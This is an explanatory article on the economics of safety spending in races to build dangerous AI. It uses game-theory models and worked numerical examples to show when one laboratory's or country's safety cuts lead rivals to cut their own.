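# Free-riding and shirking on safety in arms races: how rivals' cuts change the return on one's own safety spending

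## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

In a race to build a dangerous technology, each competitor pays for its own safety work, but an accident may harm all of them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argued in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that each competitor is tempted to spend less on safety when the others do, because its own safety work then brings it a smaller expected benefit. They held that this is true "even for actors that are likely to win the race". Including likely winners matters because a competitor that expects to lose has a simpler reason to spend less, which is that its own system may never be used.

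The claim of Emery-Xu and colleagues concerns a developer that cuts its safety work because a rival's cuts have made its own precautions achieve less. Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, are each trying to be first with a powerful new AI system, and each employs forty people on safety. C moves twenty of its forty into product development, which makes it faster but also more likely to cause an accident that would hurt A and B as much as itself. In the case the claim describes, the director of A cuts her own safety team because its precautions now prevent less, since an accident at C could ruin everyone however careful A is. She might instead hire to make up for the missing work, or cut simply because C is pulling ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues offered the claim to explain the results of simulations, in a version of their model where the winner's and the loser's safety work both affect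 the risk. They did not prove it as a separate theorem.

### The cost of safety and who benefits from it

Safety investment, written *s*, is the effort an actor spends on lowering the chance of disaster, on a scale from 0 (no effort) to 1 (enough to remove the risk). It slows the actor down. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that it requires a company to collect data, run tests and research social effects, all of which take time. Some measures also limit what the product can do, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car, and some rule out a lucrative product altogether. These burdens matter most where the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues conceded that such an advantage does not always exist, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and customers, and described their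 analysis as covering the more pessimistic cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of the same trade-off, in which companies that delay a release for further testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. It adds that governments may face a similar choice, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

Safety work benefits many more people than pay for it. When a laboratory lowers the chance of a general disaster, it cannot stop its rivals from benefiting too, and their benefit does not reduce its own. Economists call a good with these two properties a public good. Other examples are street lighting, lighthouses and clean air.

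Suppose, for example, that an accident would cost each of the three laboratories $100 million and the rest of the world $700 million. If safety work at A lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point, it reduces total expected losses by $10 million but A's own by only $1 million. If the work costs A $3 million, A will not do it, even though it would save the world as a whole more than three times that amount.

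Customers, courts and regulators can give A back some of the missing $9 million, by paying more for a safe product or by making A liable for harm to others. Askell and colleagues thought this was the most plausible explanation for why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from being early. These incentives work less well for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

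### Return on safety and best responses

The return on safety is the gain in an actor's own expected payoff from a little more safety investment, before counting the lost chance of winning. In the example above, the return to A on one percentage point of risk reduction is $1 million. Whether A gains from the work overall depends on a subtraction:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{return on safety} - \text{expected loss from a lower chance of winning}$$

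A cut in safety spending by C can change how much A's precautions are worth or how much A loses by going slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim is about the return on safety, so evidence that companies hurry when their rivals hurry does not by itself confirm it.

A best response is the choice that gives an actor the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose. If everyone else drives on the left, the best response is to drive on the left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. For example, three careless laboratories can be in equilibrium even though all three would prefer that all were careful.

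*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced two terms for how a competing firm's best response changes when its rivals change their choices. Choices are strategic complements if the best response to others doing less is to do less oneself. For example, locking the front door is worth less when a housemate leaves the back door open. Choices are strategic substitutes if the best response is instead to do more, just as carrying a large umbrella is worth more when a companion has left theirs at home.

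Bulow and colleagues' test was whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, meaning the profit they would make from doing slightly more. When C cuts its safety team, A is worse off overall because it faces a higher risk, but one more safety engineer at A could be either more or less useful than before. Bulow and colleagues also showed that firms may be strategic complements or strategic substitutes whether they compete on price or quantity. Likewise, knowing that laboratories are racing is not enough to determine which way their safety choices interact.

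Some of one AI company's safety work can substitute for another's. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supplier of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Each firm's protection depends on the sum of its own safety data and a contribution from the supplier's safety data, and each addition to the sum prevents fewer accidents than the one before. Firms therefore invest less when the supplier invests more, and have a reason to invest more when the supplier cuts back. The model covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and its firms buy from the supplier instead of racing against it. It is therefore a counterexample to any general rule that one company's neglect makes another's care less worthwhile, but not to the claim about races for a dangerous technology.

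### Free-riding and shirking in response

Two kinds of under-investment are easy to confuse. Free-riding means contributing too little because much of the benefit goes to others, and a free-rider would do this even if everyone else contributed in full. Shirking in response means cutting one's own safety because others have cut theirs, when one would otherwise have kept it up.

A small game shows the difference between them. Each of three laboratories can do one unit of safety work, which costs that laboratory 4 and benefits all three. If all of them do the work, each receives a benefit of 9 and keeps 5 after its costs. If none does, each gets nothing. The table shows three ways the benefit could grow to 9 as units are added, and the equilibria for each, excluding those in which laboratories choose at random.

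| How the benefit builds up | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 3 | 3 | 3 | Nobody does the work |
| Slowly, then fast | 1 | 3 | 5 | All do it, or nobody does |
| Fast, then slowly | 5 | 3 | 1 | Exactly one does it |

When each unit adds the same benefit, A's unit is worth 3 to A whatever B and C do. That is less than the unit's cost, so A free-rides, and a cut by C would not change A's return.

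When safety builds up slowly at first and then fast, three careful laboratories have no reason to stop, because each one's unit of safety work is worth 5 to it. If C drops out for some reason of its own, the value of A's unit falls from 5 to 3, which is below its cost, so A drops out too. B's unit is then worth only 1, and B also drops out. Nobody was free-riding at the start, yet a single cut ends all safety work. This is the pattern that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

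When the benefit of safety work rises quickly at first and then slowly, one laboratory does the work and the other two free-ride. If that laboratory stops, the return on safety work rises from 3 to 5 for each of the others, which gives one of them a reason to start. So even with free-riding, a cut by one laboratory encourages another to do more, contrary to the claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives an everyday example of that last case. A citizen who benefits from a police force that millions of others pay for has an incentive not to contribute. If there were no police, the same citizen might do best to join a local vigilante group. The incentive to hold back depends on others contributing, so a free-rider problem can exist even if holding back is not the best choice in every circumstance. The entry's general account also includes the condition that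 one member's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute. This condition fits a city of taxpayers better than a race among a few laboratories that watch one another closely.

People may also stop contributing for reasons unrelated to the return. The encyclopedia entry describes a "sucker effect", in which people are reluctant to contribute while others take advantage, because they resent it or fear ridicule. This reluctance can persist even when contributing would leave them better off. So if A cuts safety spending after C has cut, the cause may be a lower return on safety, a greater need for speed, or resentment, and an observer who sees only the two cuts cannot tell which.

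### From Hume's meadow to AI companies

David Hume noticed much of this in his *Treatise* of 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. They resemble the laboratories whose benefit builds up slowly and then fast, because each has a reason to work only while the other works. Hume thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, because each would free-ride, looking for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Mancur Olson developed the point about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book devoted to free-riding.

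In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong applied this reasoning to a possible arms race between states over advanced AI. They compared it with the race for nuclear weapons and saw the risk of accidents during development as a critical difference. An accidental AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the winner would get the benefits of being first, so states would face a collective action problem wherever speed and safety conflicted. For example, more computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but would make detailed human supervision infeasible. They also expected the states that were most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be more likely to take the lead. They found little guidance in the history of the atomic bomb on how leaders would behave. The Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere,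 so nobody had to give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe.

Shulman and Armstrong's argument implies that every state has a motive to free-ride, but not that a state should do less on safety because a rival has done less.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, applied the argument to private companies and came closer to shirking in response. They took a standard definition of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by holding back "regardless of what others do", and replaced those words with "given what we expect others will do". They then wrote down when a company should choose to be careful. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival's being careful. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if neither is careful. Care is the better choice when

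$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

If carelessness pays against either kind of rival (*c* > *a* and *d* > *b*), no value of *p* satisfies the condition, and the company holds back however much it trusts the other. If care pays only against a careful rival (*a* > *c* but *d* > *b*), the condition becomes a threshold:

$$p > \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

Suppose a company gains 1 by matching a careful rival but loses 3 by being careful alone. Being careful is then its better choice only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will be careful too, and news that the rival has cut safety spending may push its confidence below that level. Askell and colleagues accordingly put trust first among five factors that favour cooperation. The other four concern the payoffs, such as a large gain from mutual care and a small loss from being careful alone. Askell and colleagues also noted an exception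 for games in which each party does best by doing the opposite of the other, where more trust makes a company less inclined to cooperate. The same would happen among laboratories whose safety efforts are strategic substitutes.

Their account of how a race to the bottom begins, however, differs from that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A company that cuts safety moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. Its rivals' expected places fall, so they cut safety as well to recover their positions. A rival's cut matters here because it makes being slow a greater disadvantage, even if the value of the precautions stays the same. The claim of Emery-Xu and colleagues also requires that a rival's cut change the return on one's own safety spending. Whether the cut lowers that return, raises it or leaves it unchanged depends on how the actors' efforts combine into one level of risk and on whose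 efforts count.

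## How the safety efforts of several actors combine

Suppose first that nobody is racing. Several actors each choose a level of safety investment, and a disaster would cost each of them the same amount, *L*. The return to one of them from doing slightly more is then

$$\text{return on safety} = L \times \text{increase in the chance of avoiding disaster}.$$

The size of that increase depends on how the actors' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules, under which overall safety depends on the sum of all efforts, on the lowest effort (the "weakest link") or on the highest (the "best shot"). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. A single wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort, or only on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

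A fourth rule, the product, applies when each actor may independently cause a disaster that harms everyone. Everyone is safe only if no actor causes one, so the overall probability of safety is the product of the actors' individual probabilities of avoiding a disaster.

In the table, *P* is the chance of avoiding disaster at a given level of overall effort, and *P*′ is how fast that chance rises as effort increases. In the product row, each *s* is the chance that one actor causes no disaster.

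| Rule | Chance of avoiding disaster | Return on actor 1's effort | Effect of a cut by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *P*(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) | *L* × *P*′(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) | Raises the return, if benefits diminish |
| Product | *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ | *L* × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ | Lowers the return |
| Weakest link | *P*(lowest *s*) | *L* × *P*′(*s*₁) if actor 1 alone is lowest, otherwise 0 | Can lower the return to zero |
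| Best shot | *P*(highest *s*) | *L* × *P*′(*s*₁) if nobody else is higher, otherwise 0 | Can raise the return from zero |

Emery-Xu and colleagues used a further rule, a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's safety.

### Sum: others fill the gap

Suppose five laboratories can contribute to a shared body of safety research. Without it, the chance of a disaster is 40 per cent, and each unit of research halves that chance, whoever does it. Each laboratory would lose 100 in a disaster. The first unit is therefore worth 20 to each laboratory, the second 10 and the third 5.

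If a unit costs 8, the laboratories will do two units between them, because a third is worth less than 8 to any single laboratory. This is free-riding, since the third unit would be worth 25 to the five together and the fourth 12.5, both more than the cost. If laboratory A has been doing both units and drops one, the return to laboratory B on the next unit rises from 5 to 10, so B has a reason to start.

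In Varian's two-actor version, each actor has a target for total effort, beyond which a little more is not worth its cost. If actor 1's target is *x̄*₁ and actor 2 contributes *x*₂, actor 1's best response is

$$x_1 = \bar{x}_1 - x_2,$$

or nothing if actor 2 already exceeds the target. Actor 1 thus makes up the whole of any cut that leaves the total below its target. When the targets differ, the actor with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. Varian pointed out that this may be the wrong one, because an actor that could do the work more cheaply may care less about the result.

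People usually replace only part of what others withdraw if they have a limited income and other uses for it. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed contributors of this kind. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of that work, set out a contributor's choice in a form that amounts to

$$\text{own gift} = \zeta(w + g) - g.$$

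Here *w* is the contributor's income, *g* is what others give, and *ζ* is the total amount of the public good that the contributor wants. Others' gifts act like extra income because they pay for something the contributor values. Suppose someone with an income of 100 wants to devote half of *w* + *g* to the public good. If others give 60, this person wants a total of 80 and gives 20. If others cut their gifts to 40, the desired total falls to 70 and the person gives 30. The extra 10 replaces half of the 20 that others withdrew, so the total falls by only 10.

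The same response in the other direction, in which contributors give less because a government gives more, is called crowding out. Suppose the government takes 10 from this person in tax and spends it on the public good, while other people still give 60. The person's income is now 90 and everyone else, including the government, contributes 70. The desired total is still 80, so the person gives 10 instead of 20 and the tax leaves the total unchanged. Faias and colleagues explained that this neutrality holds only if the government taxes people who already contribute, and takes less from each than they were giving. Taxing those who contribute nothing does increase the total. Even among contributors, neutrality may not hold exactly. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni found that crowding out was incomplete and concluded that people get some private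 benefit from giving.

All these examples assume that each addition to total safety effort helps less than the one before. Without that assumption, one actor's cut can lower the return on the others' safety spending even under the sum rule, as it did in the three-laboratory game when the benefit grew slowly at first and then quickly.

### Product: one careless actor makes others' care worth less

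On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Terrorists had checked in a bag containing the bomb at Malta, and it was transferred at Frankfurt and again at London, where it was loaded onto the aircraft. Neither Frankfurt nor London airport inspected the bag. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) used this kind of risk to ask when an airline would pay to screen its own passengers' luggage if it had no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

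They gave each of two airlines a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own aircraft, and a probability *q* of passing one on to the other airline. Screening costs *c* and removes both risks at the airline that does it. An explosion costs the airline *L*. If airline 2 screens, then screening saves airline 1 its whole remaining risk, worth *pL*. If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 has an expected loss of *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without screening and *qL* with it. The saving is therefore

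$$pL + (1-p)qL - qL = pL(1-q).$$

This is less than *pL*, because a bomb from airline 2 may destroy the aircraft however carefully airline 1 checks its own bags. When

$$pL(1-q) < c < pL,$$

each airline will screen if it expects the other to, and neither will if it expects the other not to. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 185. Screening is worth 200 to an airline whose partner also screens, and 180 to one whose partner does not. The airlines can settle into both screening, at a cost of 185 each, or neither screening, with an expected loss of 280 each.

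The fall from 200 to 180 depends on how much damage a second explosion adds. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a more general paper, explains that the effect arises only if a second disaster adds less harm than the first, because "you only die once". If two explosions did twice the damage of one, screening would save 200 whatever the other airline did.

The effect also depends on an airline's precautions not protecting it from other airlines' carelessness. El Al did screen bags arriving from other airlines. With the same numbers, such screening, if it stopped every bomb, would be worth 200 when the partner airline was careful and 280 when it was careless, because in the second case it would remove two sources of danger. Similarly, Heal and Kunreuther noted that a fully effective vaccine is worth less to each person as more of the others get vaccinated, so the best response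 to others' neglect is more protection.

The number of actors matters most when one failure can reach all of them. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, so the danger that one airline poses to any other shrinks as the number of airlines grows. But a virus on one unprotected computer can infect a whole network. If *p* and *q* stay at 0.2 and 0.1 and the other nine actors are unprotected, protection is worth about 181 to one of ten airlines, but only about 77 to the owner of one of ten networked computers. Kunreuther and Heal showed that the return on protection falls towards zero in a very large unprotected network.

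### Five laboratories and tipping

A laboratory accident that harms everyone resembles the computer virus. Suppose five laboratories each carry a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster. Any of them can reduce its own risk to 2 per cent by spending 6. A disaster from any source costs each laboratory 100, and a second disaster adds nothing. Cutting its own risk by eight percentage points would be worth 8 to a laboratory on its own. With four others, it is worth

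$$8 \times \text{chance that the other four cause no disaster}.$$

Each careful laboratory avoids a disaster with probability 0.98, and each careless one with probability 0.90. If *k* of the other four are careful, the return is therefore

$$8 \times 0.98^{k} \times 0.90^{4-k}.$$

| Careful laboratories among the other four | Return on care | Worth its cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | Yes |
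| 3 | 6.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 5.7 | No |
| 0 | 5.2 | No |

A laboratory gains from being careful only if at least two of the others are careful. Universal care and universal neglect are both equilibria, and no mixture is stable. If all are careful, each laboratory spends 6 and has an expected disaster loss of 9.6, for a total of 15.6. If none are, each spends nothing and has an expected loss of 41.0.

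Each time a laboratory cuts safety, the return on the others' safety spending falls, but the others may not change their behaviour. If all five laboratories start out careful and two give up safety for reasons of their own, the remaining three still do best to be careful. When a third gives up, the return to the last two falls to 5.7, and they give up too. Someone who saw only the first two cuts might wrongly conclude that laboratories do not respond to one another.

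Care is harder to sustain when there are more laboratories, because each one carries a 2 per cent risk even when careful. The return on care is just above 6 with fifteen careful laboratories but drops to 5.9 with sixteen, so every laboratory then does better to be careless, whatever the others do.

The same dependence can help restore care. If all five start out careless and two become careful, care becomes worth 6.2 to each of the other three, which gives them a reason to follow. Economists call this tipping. Heal and Kunreuther defined a critical coalition as a group whose change of behaviour makes everyone else change too. When actors impose different amounts of risk on others, the smallest critical coalition consists of those that impose the most.

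In one example, three airlines each decide whether to screen for bombs. Airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others, with a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of them, while every other transfer carries a 10 per cent chance. Airlines 1 and 2 would each pay 85 to screen, but screening is worth only 63 to either of them if no other airline screens. If a regulator or trade association requires airline 3 to screen, the return to each of the others rises to at least 90, and both screen voluntarily. Airline 3 pays 200 for its screening, but its total expected cost falls from 352 to 200. The expected cost to each of the other two falls from 433 to 85, so they could profitably pay airline 3 to start screening.

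Tipping can also be cheap. A careless laboratory among the five loses about 0.75 by becoming careful alone, since it pays 6 for a return of just over 5.2. Subsidizing two laboratories by slightly more than that each would start the change, at a total cost of about 1.5. Once the others had followed, the subsidies could stop, because care would pay for itself. If care cost 5 instead of 6, no laboratory would need a subsidy.

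### Weakest link and best shot

Under the weakest-link rule, an actor gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful of the others. Varian showed that its best response is to match that actor's effort, up to the level it would choose if only its own effort counted. If a laboratory would invest 0.8 on its own and its rival cuts from 0.8 to 0.5, the laboratory's last 0.3 of effort no longer adds any safety, so it also cuts to 0.5. When both laboratories have the same costs and benefits, every level of matched effort from zero to 0.8 is an equilibrium. In the best of these equilibria, neither laboratory free-rides, although each would fully match any cut by the other. An extra unit of safety requires a unit from everyone, so each actor pays its share of the cost and receives its share of the benefit.

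Under the best-shot rule, an actor gains nothing from its own safety effort unless it does more than everyone else. One actor makes all the effort and the rest rely on it, as in Varian's version of the sum rule. If the leading actor cuts back far enough, another has a reason to take over. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free-riding to be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot, and they found this pattern in their experiments.

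The effect of adding actors also depends on the rule. Varian concluded that when actors have different costs, reliability tends to rise with the number of actors under the sum rule and fall under weakest link. A new actor may have lower costs than any existing one, which makes the system safer under the sum rule, or higher costs than all of them, which makes it less safe under weakest link.

The value of announcing one's safety effort in advance also depends on the rule. Under weakest link, the first mover can choose a high level of effort, knowing that the other actor will match it as far as that actor's own interests allow. Varian found that this leads to the safest of the possible equilibria. Under the sum rule, the first mover may instead commit to doing nothing, so that the second has to do the work. Safety is then no higher than when both choose at once. A laboratory's public promise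 to spend more on safety could therefore lead its rivals to spend more under weakest link but less under the sum rule.

### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each actor prefers to do what the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A rival's cut in safety spending can make a careful laboratory careless only in a game like the stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe an arms race, the laboratory would already have been careless.

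The five laboratories can be in either kind of game, depending on the cost of care. If care costs less than 5.2, each laboratory does best by being careful, whatever the others do. Between 5.2 and 7.4, universal care and universal neglect are both equilibria. Between 7.4 and 31.3, the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by neglecting care whatever the others do, but all would gain from universal care. Above 31.3, even universal care costs more than it saves.

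Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion despite their title. Writing for RAND, a US research organisation, they modelled two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Both countries bear an expected cost *c* if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

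$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

The left side is what a country gains by improving its chance of winning. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16. A country will therefore accelerate if *c* is below 16, but if *c* is higher, it will stay at the baseline pace as long as its rival does.

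Once the rival accelerates, the country's best response is always to accelerate too. Doing so raises its chance of winning from 30 to 50 per cent, which is still worth 16. But caution no longer brings any return. Holding back avoids the cost *c* if the rival is cautious, but an accelerating rival has already brought the full cost on both countries. Abraham and colleagues thus built in the most extreme form of the mechanism that Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed, by using a weakest-link rule for risk with only two levels of effort.

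Abraham and colleagues also considered a longer race, in which the countries choose again each round until one succeeds. Cooperation is then possible even where the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings enough benefit in the meantime. The countries can also punish a defector by accelerating in all later rounds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument that a country or company must build superintelligence because others will. The claims it disputes include Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that any arms-control agreement would probably be unstable because the temptation to break away would be too great, and Hunter Ash's argument that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

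The essay compares building with pausing. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both lose *D*. If the probability of that disaster is *q*, a side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If both pause, each gets zero. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, since neither side loses when both pause.

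One reader objected that people in power might value winning much more highly, for example if they hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. The author thought this unlikely to sway most government leaders but acknowledged that it might matter to the heads of AI companies. A higher value of *W* raises the threshold, so the same probability of disaster could put company heads in a prisoner's dilemma.

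In the essay's main model, only the winner's AI can cause the disaster, and its risk is the same whoever wins. As in the RAND model, restraint therefore does not reduce the danger once the other side builds. In reply to a comment, the author considered what would happen if the loser's AI could cause a disaster too. Building then adds a second danger even when the rival is building. If each system carries an independent risk *q*, pausing becomes the best response to a builder when *q* exceeds *W*/*D*. With a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, that happens above about 11 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt only between 10 and 11 per cent, and above that range each side should pause whatever the other does. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether one reckless actor creates nearly all the danger or each actor adds its own.

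A rival's carelessness can also reduce the value of winning. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, gives an example with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can take a risk that triples its own payoff but has an independent 50% chance of leaving both companies with nothing. Taking the risk raises a company's expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 if the other is safe, and from 0.5 to 0.75 if the other also takes the risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, but both then expect 0.75 instead of the 1 they would get if both were safe.

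The rival's risk halves the return on caution here, but it also halves what the company gives up by being cautious, because nobody can enjoy a prize after a disaster. The two effects cancel out, so the company's best response stays the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim about the return on safety can therefore be true in a race where rivals' cuts don't change anyone's best choice. In the five-laboratory example the effects do not cancel, because a laboratory pays its 6 whether or not a disaster follows.

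### Which rule fits AI safety work

The product rule suits accidents inside AI laboratories if any laboratory could cause a catastrophe that harms all of them and if their accidents are independent. Accidents may not be independent if laboratories use similar methods and so share the same hidden flaw. Suppose, in the five-laboratory example, that all careless laboratories would fail in the same circumstances, which have a 10 per cent chance of arising. One careless laboratory then creates as much danger as five. Care is worth 8 to a laboratory if all the others are careful and nothing if even one is careless, as under the weakest-link rule. Shared flaws thus strengthen the temptation to shirk when others do.

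Deliberate misuse may also follow the weakest-link rule, if a malicious user can choose the least guarded of several equally capable models. With smaller accidents, one company's failure leaves the value of another's precautions about the same. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, another's can still do further harm. Defences that protect a laboratory from its rivals' failures become more valuable when the rivals are careless, just as a vaccine is more valuable when more people are infected.

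Safety research that everyone can copy follows the sum or best-shot rule. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. It placed the technical problem of making such a system safe in the "single best effort" category, alongside defence against asteroids. One country may have enough reason to solve such a problem alone, and others can then use the solution. Restraint in a race belongs to a different category, "mutual restraint", together with the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem if they were not racing, but thought a race could lead them to put speed ahead of safety.

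Heal and Kunreuther also treated research that others can copy as a separate class. The more a firm can benefit from others' discoveries, the less reason it has to do its own research. In their model, this kind of research has only one equilibrium, so a few early investors cannot lead the rest to invest.

A single safety team may do both kinds of work. In the example from the previous section, laboratory C moved twenty of its forty safety staff into product development. If those twenty had been publishing methods that A also used, A now has a reason to hire researchers to do that work. If they had been testing C's own systems for catastrophic faults, the same work at A is now worth less. So A might spend more on research and less on testing, and an outsider who saw only its total safety budget could miss both changes.

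## Races in which only the winner's safety matters

In a race, a rival's safety cut can lower the return on a team's own safety work even if only the winner can do harm. The cut makes the rival faster, so the team is less likely to win, and its precautions help only if it wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, which several later models extend.

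In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety investment *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is enmity. At η = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

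The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, while the average gap in capability between two teams is µ/3. Skipping precautions therefore rarely changes who wins when µ is 10, but when µ is 0.1, a team that drops all precautions beats any fully careful one.

Suppose a team has a probability *P* of winning and its rivals all choose the same safety level. Its expected payoff is

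$$P \times s + (1-P)(1-\eta) \times s_{\text{rival}}.$$

With *P* held fixed, each extra unit of *s* adds *P* to this payoff. The return on safety therefore equals the team's chance of winning, and it falls when that chance falls.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first supposed that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Without this knowledge, all the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

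If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − η)*s*, so the difference is η*s* and the cut gains the team εη*s*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

$$\frac{\eta s}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{\eta n},$$

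or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When µ and η are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the probability is 80 per cent. With five teams, a team's safety work goes unused four times out of five. An extra team makes each team's precautions less likely to matter, but it does not make a small cut in safety any more effective at winning the race.

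All the teams would prefer an agreement on full safety. The agreement would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 with two teams and from 0.04 to 0.2 with five.

### How a team responds to a rival's cut

Suppose two teams are at the equilibrium of 0.5, with µ and η still equal to 1, and one cuts its safety to 0.2. If the other stays at 0.5, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, and its return on safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.25.

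Speed also becomes less valuable to the team, because it is now further behind and a small gain in score is less likely to put it in front. The expected loss from going more slowly falls from 0.5 to 0.35 per unit of safety. The return has fallen further than this loss, so the team does better to cut. Its best response to a rival at or below 0.5 is

$$s = \frac{1 + s_{\text{rival}}}{3},$$

which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when the rival drops to 0.2. Safety choices here are strategic complements, but the response is much smaller than the cut that provoked it. Even a rival with no safety at all leaves the team choosing one third.

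Friendlier teams cut their own safety more when a rival cuts. If µ and η are both 0.5, the equilibrium is again 0.5, but a rival's drop to 0.2 lowers the best response to 0.3 instead of 0.4. A friendlier team puts some value on its rival's success. When the rival becomes careless, that success is less likely, so losing the race becomes worse. This raises the value of speed but does not change the return on the team's own safety.

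### When teams know their capabilities

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', stronger teams are more careful. A team with capability *c* chooses

$$s = \frac{c}{1 + \eta(n-1)},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and µ = η = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of winning and chooses a safety level of 0.4. A team with a capability of 0.2 has a 20 per cent chance and chooses 0.1.

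Most of the danger in this case comes from weak teams, so adding teams can reduce it. When µ is 5 and η is 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak team seldom beats four others. When µ is low, more teams make the race more dangerous, as they do in the other two cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a later model of competing firms in which fragmentation shifts an industry's resources towards speed.

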